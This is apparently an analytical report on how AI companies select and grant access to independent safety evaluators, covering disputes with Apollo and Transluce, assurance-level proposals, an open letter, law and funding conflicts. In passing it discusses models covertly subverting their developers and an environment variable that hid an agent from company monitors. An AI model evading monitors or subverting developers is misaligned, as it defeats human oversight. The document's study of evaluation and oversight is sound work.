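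*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the funding problem and thinks pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic also noted that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The payments may be a defensible way to start before a better system exists, but Anthropic's own criteria for independence exclude evaluators who depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole is probably large enough to survive losing the contract, while Faculty might find it harder to criticise such an important client.

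Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), will use its own software to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

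Refusing that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence, or at least expects to be worth more later. Either way, it is awkward for Goodfire to give a neutral assessment of a company that might later buy it. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's training safer, but the public shouldn't count Goodfire as a fourth independent check on whether that training is safe.

### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

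Altman had promised employee-like access, but Transluce said its own access was "not comparable". Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators, since nobody had forced it to let them in, but thought it had fallen short of the pledge. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord, which is plausible, but didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI calls this the first phase, and Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, so the company may still provide the access Altman promised.

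In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI was limiting the entire assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that OpenAI had intended, and was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while talks were still going on. It also reports that Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said OpenAI had "walked the walk" on safety.

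Chen's word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI had always planned Apollo's work in two stages, and might intend to widen the access later. Nobody has published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has broken it. But OpenAI announced that the first stage would cover selected models, training records, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, and access to one part of one model's training sounds like much less. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine.

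If Meinke's description is accurate, Nightingale is right about the claims, because they concern subversion in testing and internal use as well as in training. Records from one part of one model's training could prove that OpenAI had rewarded subversion in that part, but if Apollo found nothing there, other parts might still have rewarded it. The same records would show almost nothing about how models behaved when OpenAI's staff used them.

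Apollo had also said earlier that the pilot didn't meet Apollo's standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If Apollo had refused to take part, it would have seen nothing. By joining, it gave OpenAI the right to announce an independent assessment before anyone knew how much the assessors would see. In return, Apollo secured the right to explain the limits of its work in public. The public learned of this limit less than three weeks after the announcement, early in the four-month pilot.

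## Rules proposed for choosing evaluators

OpenAI had no duty to meet Apollo Research's standard for a credible embedded evaluation, because Apollo had written the standard itself and no regulator enforced it. Several groups proposed more general rules in 2026. The proposals rest on expert judgement, and none of the authors has tested whether teams chosen under their rules find or report more faults than other teams. Many of the authors work for evaluators, who would get more business if companies adopted the rules.

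### Levels of assurance and levels of access

In January 2026, Brundage and 47 co-authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions about a single system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions.

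AAL-1 is the highest level that current practice achieves, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, which requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on company statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. METR says its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report could not have ruled out such deception.

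An audit also goes out of date, sometimes within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and they want the finding to lapse when one of those assumptions stops being true. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, in periodic deep reviews. A major release or serious incident would trigger another review, and automated checks would run between reviews.

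These proposals draw on current AI practice and on industries with older audit systems. Those industries provide decent evidence that outsiders can handle confidential material, as financial auditors do every year. But they don't show how many more faults an AAL-2 audit would find than an AAL-1 audit. Researchers could measure that by planting faults for auditors to find, as in the auditing games. Until they do, an audit's level is a better guide to its thoroughness than to its accuracy.

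The access taxonomy that Charnock and colleagues published in the same month describes what an evaluator receives:

| Access level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

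Time is a separate part of the taxonomy and ranges from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues drew on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts.

The three levels are convenient labels, but the experiments on access give little support for ranking access on a single scale, because the value of seeing a model's internals depended on the task. Deep access to a model may also provide only modest assurance about the company, since an evaluator with AL3 access who never sees the monitoring system can't say whether it works.

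### The open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter from an association of twelve research organisations. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. The letter has five conditions:

- No AI company owns or governs the evaluator, does other significant business with it, or makes any reward depend on its findings. The evaluator has full editorial control and discloses possible conflicts of interest.
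- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only what it must to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
- The company doesn't retaliate over unflattering findings, in court or otherwise, and the evaluator's funding is safe if it makes them.
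- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The signatories offer no evidence for these conditions, but there is some elsewhere. Banning pay that depends on the findings is sensible and easy, and OpenAI already promises this. But a ban wouldn't remove all bias, because the agents in the company-valuation experiment favoured their clients even when paid a flat fee.

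The ban on other business would exclude more organisations. It might exclude Goodfire because of its work for OpenAI's researchers, and Accenture if it does much other work with Anthropic.

The limit on redactions is weaker than it looks. Anthropic could claim that most of what it removed from METR's November assessment was intellectual property. The letter sets a time limit for the redaction process but doesn't name anyone outside the company to settle disputes.

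If evaluators published their disagreements, readers who can't see the evidence would at least learn whether the people who saw it drew the same conclusion. But several evaluators with the same methods and blind spots would find little more than one would.

### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to get useful results from the access that companies have promised. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported that people question both the state of the science and the field's independence. Working inside a company does little to help evaluators if nobody knows which test would settle the matter. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had hundreds of transcripts before they knew how much was missing.

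Apollo Research proposes to build each embedded evaluation around the developer's safety claims. Evaluators would try to verify or falsify these claims and then report on them publicly. Apollo calls its principles a minimal starting point and says that many come from auditing in other high-stakes industries. It wrote them specifically for the danger of models covertly working against their developers.

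Starting from claims forces everyone to work out what evidence would be enough. For example, a company might claim that a model never attempted subversion during internal use. If the model had done so in five sessions and an evaluator read a random tenth of the logs, the chance of missing all five would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Finding no attempts in the sample would therefore be poor support for the claim. The evaluator could say so, and the company would have to supply more logs or make a weaker claim.

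A company could choose claims that are easy to defend, and an evaluator might then confirm every one but miss the main danger because no claim covered it. Apollo reduces this risk by proposing the claims itself, but a less assertive evaluator might accept the company's list.

In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned. They want continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. A quarterly deadline suits an industry that replaces its leading models within months. Readers would also know when to expect the next report, so they could more easily notice if it didn't appear. The main evidence for working inside the company is still a few early cases, such as METR's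 discovery of the hidden flaw in Anthropic's monitoring.

### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest. Companies that sign it commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or a more innovative process, but the code doesn't explain what any of these involves. They match the three terms to access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3, so on their reading, black-box access with very little information could sometimes be enough.

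The code's safety chapter also lets a signatory go without independent evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, as long as it accounts for the extra uncertainty. A narrow definition of independence could therefore backfire, because if fewer people meet it, a company can more easily show, honestly, that it found none.

California's frontier AI law mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply by reporting that it used none. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but embedded evaluators work for someone else, so most of their protection must come from their contracts. That is presumably why the open letter includes a condition about retaliation.

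American federal policy is voluntary. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the text. Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, but it will not bind companies unless it becomes law.

### Independent of whom?

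A government evaluator can work without AI companies' money, but it depends on its own government's approval. The US Commerce Department's small evaluation centre recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

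Critics fear that the White House could have findings changed or toned down to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring more attention and money to the centre, which gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Both could happen, since a better-funded centre could do better tests and still publish less. The account of the new reporting line comes from two anonymous people. No altered finding has come to light, but outsiders can't compare findings with reports that the centre no longer publishes.

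Nonprofit evaluators face a different complaint, about where their money and staff come from. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, many of them part of effective altruism. Those charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman compares this to a charity tied to BP and Shell that paid for independent checks on oil companies.

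He then applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable funds and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure and how it looks are more of a problem than anyone's intentions.

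Bak-Coleman dismisses this reply too quickly, because selling shares removes a motive to protect a company's value. His point about appearances is stronger. Readers have to take much of METR's November assessment on trust, and people who distrust METR's donors have little reason to do that. But nobody has surveyed reasonable outsiders about these ties, and an evaluator that looks perfectly independent can still be wrong.

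Political critics object to the evaluators' views. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes METR as Anthropic's favoured evaluator and complains that its chief executive has argued for open borders. It also objects to METR's work with the RAND Corporation, which gets over half its money from the federal government. The foundation sees AI evaluators, much like the people it accuses of censoring social media, as partisans who claim to care only about safety.

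Some of the people who fear AI most have nearly the opposite worry. Gabriel Alfour, who wants to prevent human extinction from superintelligence, argues in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* that evaluations have ended up helping AI companies. *Evaluating AI Capabilities*, by Torchbearer Community, a group Alfour co-founded, adds that evaluators depend on companies for access, timing and the terms of non-disclosure agreements. It also summarises his argument that even a trustworthy warning matters only if somebody is required to act on it.

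These critics expect the bias to run in different directions, so they can't all be right about its effect, even if every tie they describe is real. Anyone with access can check whether an environment variable hides an agent from a company's monitors, and a chief executive's opinion on immigration has no bearing on the answer. An evaluator's outlook matters more in deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

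The Trump administration has criticised effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that critics call this criticism a distraction from growing public concern about AI. They may be right about the administration's motives, but that doesn't answer Bak-Coleman's question about money.

A shared outlook can also affect which dangers evaluators look for. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. An evaluator whose donors want to prevent catastrophe may assess bioweapons risks very well but never test whether a chatbot gives poor medical advice. Hiring evaluators with different priorities might correct that, but rules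 about shares and friendships wouldn't.

### Rules for putting a team together

Most proposals combine several rules, which address different weaknesses and have different costs:

| Rule | What it is meant to prevent | Evidence for it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period between company and evaluator jobs | Loyalty to an old employer, or hope of a future one | Weak: the study of bank examiners found no sign that hopes of a bank job made them lenient | Excludes people with recent knowledge |
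| Rotation | Growing leniency | Mixed, from company audits | Loses knowledge of the company |
| Pooled funding | Pressure from the client that pays | Good in Gujarat, as part of a package | Somebody has to fill and run the pool |
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | Good in Gujarat, in the same package | Needs enough evaluators with similar skills |
| Paired inside and outside teams | Shared blind spots and buried findings | Indirect, from bank examinations and software bounties | More staff, and more chances for tests to leak |

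Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for favourable auditors. Standard contracts would reduce differences like those between the terms OpenAI gave Apollo and Transluce. But a company could still choose the evaluator with the most lenient reputation, as Gujarat's factories could despite a certification system.

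Brundage and colleagues suggest a body to audit evaluators, similar to the American regulator of accounting firms. The body could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. This is one of the few proposals that could provide a way to check whether evaluators' reports are accurate, especially if the body repeated some of their tests.

Strict rules on conflicts of interest can exclude too many of the few people with the necessary skills. Suppose 120 people can evaluate frontier models well. If a two-year cooling-off period excluded half of them, and a rule against close friends in the industry excluded half of the rest, 30 would remain. That is enough to assign six people to each of five companies, with nobody left to replace them or check their work. A ban on joining an AI company afterwards would also put off some good candidates, because evaluation is a small field and AI companies are the obvious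 next employers.

Excluding individuals is less drastic than excluding whole organisations because the organisation can still take the job, though a recused colleague may still influence the team informally. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and refuses work that would misrepresent its results. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators subcontract or form consortia when no single organisation has all the expertise.

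Rotation conflicts with continuous assessment unless the departing team hands over what it learned. Random assignment works best when evaluators are interchangeable. Those who measured smoke and waste water more or less were, but AI evaluators specialise in anything from biology to interpretability. A regulator could draw at random within each speciality, but this gives little protection if a speciality has only two candidates. Random assignment also requires a company to accept an evaluator it didn't choose, which no company is likely to do voluntarily.

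Pooled funding again raises the question of whom an evaluator should be independent of. If the government pays into the pool, evaluators could face the kind of pressure that people fear at CAISSI. If philanthropists pay, Bak-Coleman's objection would apply. If AI companies contribute voluntarily, any of them can withdraw after a bad report. A compulsory levy would prevent that, but it would require a law, and a legislature could later cut the levy.
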